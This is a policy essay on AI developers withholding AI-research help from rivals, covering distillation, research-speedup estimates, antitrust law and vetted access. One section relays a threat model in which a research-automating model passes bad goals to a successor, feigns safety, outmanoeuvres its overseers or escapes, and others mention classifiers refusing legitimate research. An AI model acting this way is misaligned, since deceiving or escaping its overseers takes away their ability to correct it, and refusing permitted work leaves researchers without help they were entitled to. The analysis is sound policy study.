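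China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless. It described distillation as a common and neutral technique that American companies use too, including on Chinese models, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). It threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese firms. The American agencies also call distillation legitimate in general, but they object to its scale, the false identities and the breach of the companies' terms. In the statement as Xinhua reported it, the ministry did not answer the specific claim about Fable 5 and Kimi K3.

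Distillation is easier to detect than a few engineers asking for help, because it usually takes so many requests. Google reported a campaign of 100,000 queries to Gemini. US security agencies advise developers to respond to suspected distillation by subtly altering the answers to make the copied data less useful. Hsiao (2026), in *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers*, points out that this means not telling the user that the answers have been altered. Anthropic had dropped a similar policy for AI research in June.

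Secretly altering answers might work better against distillation, since a lab that has collected millions of answers can't easily check them all. But the advisory also says that Chinese companies run sophisticated quality checks to detect such countermeasures. An honest customer who triggers the detector by mistake probably doesn't run such checks. If the developer discovers a distillation campaign only after the new model is trained, it can close the accounts, but the other lab keeps the model.

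## How much withholding slows other developers

How long withholding delays a rival depends on how much a released model speeds up AI research (premise 1) and how much of that speed-up the rival can get elsewhere.

Published estimates of the speed-up from AI measure different things. Some measure how quickly a person finishes a task. Others measure how much more useful work a researcher does in the same time (researcher uplift) or how fast a lab's models improve (the pace of progress). A tool that doubles the speed of coding raises the pace of progress by much less, because researchers don't only write code and their experiments need computing power.

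### Faster tasks and faster researchers

METR has run experiments that randomly assign whether an open-source programmer may use AI on a given task. In early 2025, AI made the programmers about 20% slower, though they thought it had made them about 20% faster. In a February update, METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced the time taken by 18% for programmers who came back for a later round and by 4% for new recruits. Both estimates are compatible with no effect, since the ranges run from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning programmers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new recruits. The estimates probably understate the speedup, because people who expected AI to help a lot were less willing to take part and risk having to work without it.

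Surveys give higher figures. In May, METR (2026) reported that people who use AI at work estimated it had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2 and their speed by a factor of 3. METR's staff, who know how badly people judged such effects in 2025, gave the lowest estimates of any group. According to The Decoder, Anthropic asked 130 employees in March how much Mythos Preview had raised their output, and the median answer was a factor of 4. Anthropic thinks the real number is a bit lower.

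Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, tried to do without people's impressions by starting from the amount of code. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors each merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If coding used to take a share β of a researcher's time, and code output rises by a factor M while everything else stays the same, a standard economic model gives an uplift of

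U = M^β

With M = 8 and β = 0.5, U is 2.83. The model assumes that code can partly replace other work, and U stayed between 2.75 and 2.91 when Kwa made that replacement easier or harder. If coding is now extremely fast but extra code adds little, researchers spend the time they save on other work. If extra code adds a lot, they spend more time coding, so coding itself must have sped up less to produce the same 8-fold increase.

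The weak point is M. Anthropic itself says the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. AI may write longer code for the same job, and people ask it for programs they would not have written by hand. In METR's earlier experiment, programmers who could use AI wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines. Kwa calculates that a factor of 1.83 would reduce the uplift to about 2, and considers 2.5 a reasonable central estimate.

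To get from researchers to research, Kwa uses a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

research speed-up = (labour uplift)^0.55 × (growth in computing)^0.45

An uplift of 2.83 with no extra computing speeds up research 1.77 times, and doubling the pace takes an uplift of about 3.5.

### The pace of progress at Anthropic

Anthropic's safety policy treats AI doubling the pace of progress as an early warning. In its August Risk Report, which describes the situation on 15 July, the company judged that AI was speeding up its research but, according to thezvi, not quite doubling its pace. METR saw a private version of the report and much other internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed the doubling threshold.

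A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is the most thorough attempt so far to measure the effect at a leading lab. Over eleven weeks, METR interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on benchmarks, computing and staffing. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

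The main published measurement of how fast Anthropic's models are improving uses the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale on which Epoch AI combines many benchmarks. METR estimates that they are improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4 (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training does not explain the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and that other causes mattered more in late 2025.

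Outsiders can't check that guess, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it removed information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That worry, which is also behind the restriction on Fable 5, has made premise 1 harder to test.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, used METR's figures to estimate how much of the acceleration comes from AI. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) puts AI's contribution at 1.7 times the historical pace. Taking 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale gives a similar figure, 2^0.8, or 1.74. The same calculation on METR's figures of 1.3 and 3 gives 1.2 and 2.4, so the estimate is only as reliable as METR's two judgments. The estimate surprised the group, whose most aggressive forecast three months earlier had given less than a 4% chance of 1.7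 or more by November.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks doubling the pace of progress implies a far larger researcher uplift than Kwa's 3.5. A model's ability depends on the computing power used to train it multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. If computing power grows no faster than before, the doubling has to come entirely from methods, which must then improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast. Finding better methods takes both experiments and people. If the two matter equally, the uplift has to be the square of that speedup, or 4 to 9 times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the uplift has to keep rising to hold the new pace. Cotra estimates an uplift of about 10, close to the roughly 12 that Anthropic's staff informally report with internal models.

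In August, by contrast, the AI Futures Project cited a private estimate by Greenblatt that AI had multiplied the output of AI research labour by 1.7. Models improved between the two estimates, but probably not enough to explain a sixfold difference. It is fairly clear that AI speeds up AI research, but not by how much.

None of these studies measured how much a released model speeds up another company, which is the subject of premise 1. Anthropic's staff have better models than its customers, including Model 2, which scored 62.8% on the company's CoBench test against 50.3% for Mythos 5. They also have more chips than most rivals, and tools built around Claude. A rival's engineers probably work faster with Fable than with no AI, but 1.7 is better read as the speedup a leading lab gets from its own models than as the speedup a rival gets from a released one.

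### Subtracting the best substitute

Withholding sets a rival back only by the difference between Fable and the next best model, which is often small among the leading developers. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in October, Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the same as Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place with Claude Opus 5.5. A lab that Anthropic's classifier blocked could therefore use a Google model that was as good overall, or a better one from OpenAI, provided those companies did not block the same work.

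Open-weight models are further behind, but no developer can refuse to serve them. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days they took to match scores that proprietary models had already achieved. On 3 December, the lag was 93 days for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 days for Amazon Ergo. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) reports that the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored about as well as the best closed models of six to seven months earlier.

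Neither lag was measured on AI research, and the difference between them shows how much the result can depend on the subject and model chosen. Companies also tend to publish the benchmarks on which their models do well, so the practical lag may be longer. Still, these models are substitutes for much of the work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues wrote in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (August 2026) that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agentic tasks that had earned Anthropic a fortune.

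### A simple model of the delay

A project that would take T months without AI takes T/s months with a model that speeds it up by a factor of s. Suppose a rival's project would take 24 months without AI. It would take 16 months with the withheld model, which speeds it up by a factor of 1.5, and 17.8 months with the best substitute, which speeds it up by a factor of 1.35. Withholding the model therefore delays the rival by 1.8 months, not the 8 months we would get by ignoring the substitute.

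These numbers are invented but not unreasonable. They correspond to labour uplifts of about 2.1 and 1.7 under Greenblatt's formula. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Situation | Speed-up with the withheld model | Speed-up without it | Months with it | Months without it | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One developer withholds | 1.5 | 1.35 | 16.0 | 17.8 | 1.8 |
| One withholds, and evasion regains half the lost speed-up | 1.5 | 1.425 | 16.0 | 16.8 | 0.8 |
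| All leading developers withhold | 1.5 | 1.2 | 16.0 | 20.0 | 4.0 |
| All withhold, and evasion regains half | 1.5 | 1.35 | 16.0 | 17.8 | 1.8 |
| Speed-ups are much larger, and the substitute is close behind | 5 | 4.5 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 0.5 |
| Speed-ups are much larger, and the substitute is far behind | 5 | 2 | 4.8 | 12.0 | 7.2 |

Withholding slows other developers substantially only if their substitute falls well behind the withheld ability. A larger speed-up is not enough by itself. If the substitute gives nine tenths of the speed-up, a project takes 11% longer however large the speed-up is, and the shorter the project, the less time that 11% adds.

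The table also assumes that the restriction covers the whole project. Anthropic's restriction mainly covers the infrastructure of very large models. If that is a quarter of the work, and the rival can use Fable freely for the rest, the delay in the first row drops from 1.8 months to about two weeks. The delay could be longer if the restricted part stops other work from proceeding, as a training system that keeps crashing would. It could also be zero if engineers can fix the system while their colleagues are waiting for something else.

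Whatever the size of these speed-ups, withholding can't delay a rival by more than the time open-weight models lag behind the withheld ones. Suppose open-weight models always give the same help as the withheld models of three months earlier. A rival could wait three months, carry out the project exactly as it would have with the withheld models, and finish three months late. Because it can work during those three months instead of waiting, its delay must be shorter.

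### If every leading developer withholds

Under joint withholding, a rival has to rely on open-weight models, which raises the delay in the invented example from 1.8 to 4 months. But four months is longer than the 93 days by which open-weight models lag overall, so it would be possible only if they were further behind in AI research, as they seem to be in cybersecurity, or if withholding also slowed their makers.

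An agreement would also be fragile. If one leading developer kept selling unrestricted help with AI research, the delay would fall back to 1.8 months, and that developer would win the customers the others had turned away. The leading American companies also couldn't force Moonshot AI or Z.ai to join, and those two have little reason to join an arrangement directed partly at them. Both companies can also use their own models, including unreleased ones.

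Joint withholding would more effectively slow a developer that has no strong model of its own and can't easily run a large open-weight one. But such a developer is also less likely to build a dangerous frontier model soon.

### Falling costs, chips, staff and data

AI abilities spread to other developers even if nobody shares a model. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) attributes this to the falling cost of training. Chips give more computing per dollar each year, and better methods need less computing for the same result. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The computing to train OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic said it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of the price.

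Pilz and colleagues distinguish an access effect, in which more developers can afford a given level of ability, from a performance effect, in which everyone gets more ability for the same money. Because the performance effect also helps the leaders, they can stay ahead while older abilities spread. They lose their advantage only if extra ability stops being useful, for instance because a task is already solved.

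The paper cites estimates that computing per dollar doubles about every two years as chips improve, and that the computing needed for image classification halved every nine months. If both rates applied to language models, the cost of reaching a given ability would halve about every six and a half months. A $100 million training run would cost $28 million a year later, or $71 million if only chips improved.

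Withholding doesn't affect chip prices, but it could slow how quickly outsiders' methods improve. If it slowed them by a tenth, so that the computing needed halved every ten months instead of nine, outsiders would reach the $28 million level about four weeks later. The leaders can probably slow outsiders more by keeping their own discoveries secret. In their basic model, Pilz and colleagues assume that everyone benefits equally from better methods, but they note that proprietary advances would widen the gap between leaders and outsiders.

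Chips also limit how many experiments a rival can run. Kwa writes that computing for AI is tripling every year. By Greenblatt's formula, this growth speeds up research 1.64 times, as much as a labour uplift of 2.5 would. Help from a model matters less to a lab that is waiting for chips. If the lab's labour uplift fell from 2.5 to 2.2, its research would slow by only about 7%, and by less if its staff already had more ideas than they could test.

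Help with kernels is an exception, because a faster kernel gets more work out of the same chips. Under the same formula, a kernel that raised a lab's effective computing by 20% would speed up its research by about 9%, which makes Anthropic's choice of targets look sensible.

Pilz and colleagues also point out that large training runs need talented researchers as well as computing power. Withholding probably hurts a lab with money and chips but few experienced engineers the most, since the model would have supplied the expertise it lacks. If the withheld model would make such a lab 2 times as fast and the substitute 1.5 times as fast, its 24-month project would take 16 months instead of 12.

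Data may limit some developers more than engineering does, but there seems to be no published estimate of how much more. Cheaper models can do much of the data work that models help with, so losing access to the best model may slow a rival only a little.

### Whether small delays compound

Supporters of withholding can answer that a month or two matters more than it sounds, because AI increasingly improves AI. A lab that falls slightly behind has a weaker model to help build its next one, so it falls further behind with each generation. This argument's premise has become more plausible. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration. RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. In the most extreme case Anthropic considers, progress within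 a year would equal a thousandfold to ten-billionfold increase in effective scale.

To test the argument with the simple model, suppose the rival's project has four stages that would each take six months unaided, and the speed-up from the best models rises from 1.5 in the first stage to 2, 3 and 5 in the others. With full access, the rival finishes in 10.2 months. If the substitute always gives nine tenths of the speed-up, it finishes in 11.3. The delay is 1.1 months, compared with 1.8 in the version without acceleration, because the later stages are shorter and losing a tenth of the speed-up adds less time to each.

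Acceleration makes the delay shorter, but the delay represents more research. By the last stage, when work goes five times as fast as it would unaided, a delay of 1.1 months is worth 5.7 months of unaided work. Without acceleration, a delay of 1.8 months is worth only 2.7. So a small delay can leave a rival with a much weaker model than it would otherwise have had on a given date, even though the rival reaches each level of ability only a few weeks late. Which effect matters more depends on why the developer wants the delay. Withholding gives a government only a few weeks to prepare, but it gives a leader that wants to be stronger than a careless rival a larger margin.

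If the rival's own models are good enough to take over after the first stage, withholding delays the rival by about two weeks during that stage. The delay doesn't grow afterwards, even as progress accelerates.

The delay grows if the substitute falls further behind at each stage. If the substitute speeds up the rival's work by factors of 1.35, 1.6, 2 and 2.5 in successive stages, the rival needs 13.6 months, a delay of 3.4 months. The substitute could fall further behind if withholding slowed the companies that make substitutes. For example, if Moonshot AI takes six months to develop a model with Fable's help and 6.7 months without it, its lag grows by two thirds of a month with each model, from three months to five after three models. If the restriction covers only a quarter of its work, the lag grows by half a month over the three models.

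There is no sign yet that withholding has slowed other developers. Nearly six months after Anthropic introduced the restriction, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Moonshot may have used Fable 5's answers to train that model's predecessor. But nobody knows what the lag would have been without the restriction, and figures like these would not show a difference of two weeks.

Small delays also take time to add up. Lifland and colleagues now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. If they are right, a rival that builds a new model every six months will build only about two more before a leading developer has such AI.

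## Competition, fairness and the gap between insiders and outsiders

A delay of a few weeks is a modest benefit, so premise 6, that the delay does more good than harm, depends on how much withholding harms other people. Premise 2, that outsiders' progress is dangerous because some of them are careless, is also open to dispute. The company making that claim earns more when its competitors progress slowly.

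### Safety as a cover for blocking rivals

Dean Ball's complaint that the hidden limits made AI safety look like an excuse for monopoly also applies, with less force, to the open ones. Andrew Ng, who founded the Google Brain research team, asked people to imagine Microsoft forbidding customers to write competing software with its tools, or Google forbidding users to look up how to build a rival search engine. He added that Anthropic had benefited from openly published research, including Google's paper on the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

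Anthropic's earlier conduct supports the critics, because it was already denying its models to competitors, for reasons that look commercial, before it restricted Fable 5. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) describes three cases. In 2025 Anthropic stopped supplying Claude to Windsurf, a start-up that made coding software, when OpenAI was about to buy the company. Anthropic's chief science officer said it would be "odd" to sell Claude to OpenAI. In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI itself, which had been comparing Claude with its own models on coding, writing and safety. In January 2026 it blocked xAI, which was using Claude through the code editor Cursor.

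Companies often decline to equip their competitors, and few people object. In 2006 Microsoft did something a little like what Ng imagined when it let other developers copy Office's new menu design for free, unless their products competed with Office. A safety argument also isn't false just because the company making it profits. If a careless lab would do harm with Fable's help, it would do so whatever Anthropic's motives were.

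Anthropic's motives affect how far outsiders should rely on its word. If the company would have imposed the restriction for commercial reasons alone, its decision is no evidence that the danger is real. Outsiders would then need other evidence, and Anthropic itself is unsure whether faster AI development raises risk overall.

Anthropic restricts careful and careless rivals alike and exempts itself, as a purely commercial company would. A company worried about careless developers would help careful ones, even competitors, and a company worried about the overall pace of AI research would restrain itself too. A safety motive fits this pattern only if Anthropic thinks it is more careful than nearly all its rivals, or can't tell which of them are careful. It can't judge the safeguards of a customer using a false account, but it can read what Google publishes about its safeguards.

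### American law on refusing to deal

Section 2 of the Sherman Act makes it illegal to monopolise a market, or try to, by anticompetitive means. Anthropic is probably too small for this law to be a serious threat. Brookings cites an estimate by Menlo Ventures, an Anthropic investor, that the company had 40% of the business market for language models at the end of 2025, ahead of OpenAI with 27% and Google with 21%. American courts usually require a considerably larger share before they call a company a monopolist.

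Even a monopolist may usually refuse to deal with its competitors. A federal appeals court applied this rule in January 2026 in *AliveCor, Inc. v. Apple Inc*. AliveCor had made a feature that detected irregular heart rhythms from the Apple Watch's pulse readings. Apple changed how the Watch calculated the readings and stopped sharing the old kind, so AliveCor's feature no longer worked properly. Apple introduced its own heart-rhythm feature at about the same time. The court ruled for Apple, even though Apple didn't dispute that it had a monopoly over such apps on its watch.

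The court repeated three reasons that the Supreme Court gave for the rule in *Trinko* (2004). Forced sharing gives companies less reason to invest, requires judges to set prices and terms, which they do badly, and makes competitors negotiate, which may help them collude. The court also cited *The Antitrust Duty to Deal in the Age of Big Tech* (Hovenkamp, 2022) on free-riding, which becomes a concern when a competitor asks a company to help build a product that the competitor can't build alone. A lab that wants Claude's help to build a rival to Claude is asking for something similar, although it pays for the help.

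One of the rule's two narrow exceptions comes from a 1985 case about skiing in Aspen. The owner of three of the four mountains stopped offering a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth, and wouldn't sell that competitor tickets even at full retail price. The Supreme Court took this as a sign that the company was giving up profit to hurt a rival. Anthropic also gives up some revenue when it blocks a paying customer. But it has never sold Fable without the restriction, so it has not ended an earlier arrangement for that model, and it can offer safety as a reason.

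The other exception covers "essential facilities", things that competitors need and can't reproduce or get elsewhere. The Supreme Court has never endorsed this exception, though the court in AliveCor's case accepts it. AliveCor lost on this point because Apple's own feature didn't use the disputed data. A competitor suing Anthropic could have a stronger argument, since Anthropic uses its unrestricted models for research. It would probably still lose, because OpenAI and Google sell comparable models.

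Hovenkamp calls the American standard "virtually impossible to satisfy". Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, is more hopeful about such cases in *Antitrust for the AI Era* (2026). He points to a 2020 ruling in which another appeals court rejected Comcast's claim that *Trinko* had ended such cases.

### European law on restricting access

European law could be harder on a developer, but only if the developer is dominant. In September 2026 the European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026) set out how it judges companies that use a dominant position to exclude competitors. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *European Commission Publishes Landmark Guidelines on Exclusionary Abuses by Dominant Companies* (2026), dominance is generally unlikely, but not impossible, below a 40% market share. Menlo's estimate puts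 Anthropic at that threshold. But a regulator would need figures for Europe, and would first have to decide which products belong to the same market.

If Anthropic were dominant, the outcome might depend on whom it had built the model for. When a company develops a product solely for its own use, a competitor can demand access only if it can't compete without the product and the refusal could eliminate all effective competition from that competitor. An available substitute usually defeats the claim, even if it isn't as good. When a company develops a product for others to use and then restricts access for some of them, a competitor doesn't have to show that the product is indispensable, only that the restriction departs from normal competition and is capable of excluding competitors.

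The stricter test would probably apply to Model 2, which Anthropic has never sold, and the looser one to Fable. So a dominant developer might take a greater legal risk by selling a restricted model than by keeping the whole model to itself. Anthropic could reply that it never developed the restricted ability for customers. The hidden limits would have been especially hard to defend, because the Commission's examples of possible abuse include opaque terms and unfair conditions that degrade access.

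A dominant company can defend its conduct on safety grounds, but it has to produce convincing evidence, not general or theoretical claims, and show that no less restrictive measure would achieve the same aim. The guidelines also cite a 1991 case that Hilti, a maker of nail guns, lost. Hilti had made it difficult for customers to use other companies' nails, which it said were unsafe. The court held that it is not a dominant company's role to eliminate, on its own initiative, products it considers dangerous.

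Premise 2 resembles Hilti's argument. Anthropic honestly admitted that the effects of acceleration are hard to quantify, but a competitor's lawyer would quote that admission against it. Anthropic's position would be stronger if it were following a law or an impartial technical standard, because the Commission accepts either as a sign of a genuine public interest.

Withholding research ability is fairly safe legally if rivals can easily switch to another company's model, but it then does little for safety. The harder it is to switch, the more the restriction delays rivals and the stronger their legal claim against it.

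### Contract terms

Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, doubt that courts would enforce terms that forbid customers to build competing models. When they wrote, no developer had sought damages or a court order for a breach, although some had suspended accounts. If they are right, Anthropic may not be able to enforce such terms in court, but a classifier can block a customer's request without a judge. The customer then has to complain or sue to get the help back.

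### Complaints so far

Several disputes in 2026 concerned access to AI models or anticompetitive conduct by AI companies, but they didn't challenge the restriction. If anyone has filed a complaint about the restriction itself, it has attracted little notice. In June, Legion, which makes software for lawyers, sued the US government over losing access to Fable 5, which Anthropic had disabled because of a US export order (The Star, *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model*, 2026). In August, several groups asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate AI companies for anticompetitive conduct, but their letter was about companies that buy books and destroy them (Axios, *FTC urged to investigate AI firms for destroying books*, 2026).

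The most relevant case is a proposed class action filed on 18 September against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. Paying subscribers accuse the companies of agreeing to slow AI development, which would make subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They don't object to a company slowing down on its own.

Antitrust law also treats agreements between competitors much more strictly than one company's decisions. This is a problem for withholding, which causes a longer delay only if all the leading developers take part. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause, and an agreement to withhold help from other developers could face the same objection. Each company could still adopt the restriction independently.

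Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that the three companies were sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum to counter distillation. They were unsure how much they could lawfully share, according to the International Center for Law & Economics. The acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division wouldn't comment on the effort, but told Semafor (*DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*) that his staff has daily discussions about collaboration between AI companies.

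### Researchers, small firms and other countries

A university or small company that obeys Anthropic's terms can't use false accounts or resellers to avoid the restriction, so the restriction may limit it more than the foreign labs Anthropic worries about.

In *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers*, Lambert objects to the idea that a few companies with the best models will direct most scientific progress. He argues that science advances when many independent people test one another's ideas and come to accept them, which can't happen inside one organisation. Goldman quotes a broader claim by Behnam Neyshabur, the former Anthropic researcher, that concentrating these abilities slows science and technology and does humanity more harm than good.

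Most researchers probably lose little in practice, because few academics work on the infrastructure of very large models. Lambert wrote after the reversal that he could now test whether Fable was restricted in his own work, and that the secrecy had reduced his trust in Anthropic more than an open restriction would have.

Some people lose more. A reader of Lambert's post asked Fable why so few researchers had followed up a 2012 paper on reinforcement learning, and the classifier flagged the question. Another reader, who builds language models of genomes, decided not to try Fable. These are anecdotes from June, and Anthropic has improved its classifiers since. But Anthropic's figures on mistaken refusals leave out researchers who give up on a model, because those researchers never trigger the classifier.

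Contracts can discourage researchers too. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Muir et al., 2026) compared the November 2025 terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and found that some were much stricter than others. A group using several models may therefore need to check several contracts before starting an experiment.

Foreign users also worry that a decision in the United States could suddenly deprive them of a tool. Within days of Fable's release, the American export order barred foreign nationals from using it, and Anthropic switched it off for everyone. Legion is an American company, but some of its programmers are Canadians working from Canada. The order had nothing to do with Anthropic's restriction on AI research, but both showed people abroad that they could lose access this way. Ng expects other countries to respond by investing more in alternatives, as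 China did after the United States limited its access to chip technology. If they do, withholding will help create substitutes that people can use instead, which will make it ineffective.

### Vetted access

Lambert's remedy is a programme that gives the model without the safeguards to academics, people at non-profits and other outside researchers. He compares it to "know your customer" rules, under which banks check who their clients are.

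Anthropic already gives some users wider access in other fields. Security teams and life scientists can apply for looser classifiers, and selected partners get Mythos. In late June the government allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Fortune (2026). Some of this access comes through Project Glasswing, a consortium that uses Mythos to find and repair security flaws. Madhavi Singh, writing in ProMarket, warns that such an exclusive group could become a front for a cartel and needs regulatory oversight.

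Anthropic's help pages offer AI researchers nothing similar, though the company may have private arrangements.

An access programme for AI researchers would be harder to design than one for vaccine laboratories. When Anthropic verifies a vaccine laboratory, it mainly has to establish that the people are who they say they are and won't make a weapon. An honest AI researcher may still find a better way to train models, which is what Anthropic wants to slow down. Checking identity therefore solves only part of the problem, and how much is left depends on the applicant.

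| Applicant | What Anthropic could check | What would still worry it |
|---|---|---|
| University group | Identity, staff and computing budget | It publishes its methods |
| Independent researcher | Identity and past work | No institution answers for them |
| Start-up | Owners, investors and customers | It may become a competitor |
| Open-model developer | Identity, scale and safety record | Anyone can copy and alter its models |
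| Foreign lab | Owners, where public records are reliable | Its government may demand the results |

Open-model developers are the most difficult case, and Lambert has been one. Premise 2 implies that Anthropic should be especially reluctant to help them, but Anthropic could take scale into account. OLMo 2 32B, from the open family that Lambert worked on, has 32 billion weights and was trained on about 6 trillion tokens. Its training took about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations by the formula C = 6ND, a little over 1% of the threshold in California's law on frontier AI. A programme with a limit on scale could admit a project like this and still exclude the largest open-weight labs, though it couldn't prevent those labs from using what the project publishes.

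Any application process also favours large organisations. If the forms take ten hours, a lab with 50 researchers spends 12 minutes per person, while a student working alone spends all ten hours and is less likely to get in.

Then someone has to decide who qualifies for access. If Anthropic decides, it will be judging its own critics and possible competitors. Under the European guidelines, a similar conflict of interest is inherently harmful. It arises when a dominant company both regulates a market and competes in it, and can shut out competitors at its discretion, without clear and non-discriminatory criteria. Anthropic isn't a regulator, but deciding who may use the best tools for AI research comes close to regulating. An independent panel would be fairer if Anthropic agreed to be bound by its decisions.

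### The ability that insiders keep

Jeremy Howard objected that Anthropic was hindering other labs while using its best model to advance the frontier. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a summer 2026 post from the AI Futures Project, raises a related worry about companies that keep their strongest models for internal use.

The post argues that the most dangerous step comes before public release, when a company lets a model do AI research on its own. That model builds its successor and can pass its goals on to it. If those goals are bad, or serve only a small group of people, it will probably be too late to intervene by the time the successor is ready for release. The successor might pretend to be safe, outmanoeuvre the people trying to stop it, or escape. It might also be so useful that the company's competitors and its government push for its release.

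The public sees only older models and underestimates what is coming. Anthropic began using the first version of Mythos internally on 24 February and had not released it four months later. The post's author would have released it soon after training, to give society more time to react, spread power more widely, and give outside safety researchers a better tool.

These arguments are mainly about delaying whole models, and the post is fairly sympathetic to withholding one ability. It calls the acceleration of AI research plausibly the biggest drawback of public release. The author guesses that the benefits of release are still greater, and suggests safeguards like Anthropic's might reduce the drawback. So by the post's reasoning, selling Fable with the restriction is better than not selling it.

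However, the restriction maintains the gap for AI research, the ability that matters most to the post's argument. Outsiders can test how well Fable drafts a contract or repairs a program, but they have more trouble finding out how much it would help build its own successor, which they need to know to judge how fast progress inside the company might become.

Anthropic can partly solve this by giving evaluators more access than customers, as it did when METR interviewed its staff and examined private data. A few evaluators can check a company's claims, but they can't replace the many researchers who might notice something nobody thought to test. The post's similar guess is that limited outside access misses most of the benefits of public release.

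### What a careful leader's lead is worth

The main reply to Howard is that some developer will be ahead, and it should be a careful one. A longer lead would also let that developer slow down with less risk of being overtaken. If a leader is three months ahead and withholding delays its rivals by another 1.8 months, as in the earlier invented example, the leader can spend that extra time on safety work and still be three months ahead.

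This assumes that the leader is more careful than its rivals and will use the time for safety. Suppose an extra month of lead lowers the risk by some amount if the leader spends it on safety, and raises it by half as much if the leader just pulls further ahead. Withholding then lowers the risk on balance only if the chance that the leader spends the month on safety is more than one in three. If the two effects are the same size, the chance has to be more than one in two.

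There is little evidence that Anthropic would use an extra month this way. Huamani reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on 12 September urging the whole industry to slow down, and that the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed. The essay is a sign that Amodei takes the danger seriously, but he proposed a joint slowdown, which doesn't show what Anthropic would do with a lead of its own.

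The argument also depends on Anthropic having a lead. With Google and OpenAI as close as they were in October, a delay of a few weeks would help Anthropic keep up or edge ahead, but would leave it little time to spare for safety. If OpenAI were in front, Anthropic's restriction might increase OpenAI's lead over everyone else.

### Rules that would bind the developer too

Other rules would divide the burden differently.

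| Rule | Limits the developer's own AI research | Gives outsiders the full ability | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's restriction | No | No | The developer can pull further ahead |
| Vetted access | No | Some of them | Someone has to choose who gets it |
| Equal treatment of customers | No | Probably | Careless labs benefit too |
| Release before internal research | Until release | Yes | The ability spreads at once |
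| Ban on recursive self-improvement | Yes | No | Hard to define, and foreign labs can ignore it |

*To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026) proposes an equal-treatment rule like those that once applied to railways and telephone companies. Under the rule, a company that sells access to a model could not unjustly give competitors worse prices, speed or quality. The proposal is aimed mostly at protecting start-ups that build applications, but it might also cover a classifier that sends a rival's requests to a weaker model. A safety exception could permit the classifier, but people would then dispute again whether the danger is real. Europe's Digital Markets Act already imposes similar duties on large platforms, but Ramzanali and Wheeler note that the Commission decided not to extend it to generative AI.

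*Beware delaying public deployment* favors a rule for models that can do all or nearly all AI research by themselves. A company would have to release such a model to the public before using it for its own research. This would eliminate the head start that insiders now get. But it would also give everyone the ability to automate AI research when that ability was most valuable, which withholding is supposed to prevent. A developer could combine the rule with withholding by first releasing the model with AI research restricted. The public would then see most of what the model could do before the developer used it to build a successor, but only insiders could use it for AI research.

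Representative Greg Casar wants to stop insiders as well. In November 2026 he called a ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress, according to the magazine Reason. Unlike Anthropic's restriction, such a ban would slow the leading American companies along with everyone else in the country, which would directly address Howard's objection. But it would not stop the foreign labs that Anthropic's restriction is meant to slow.

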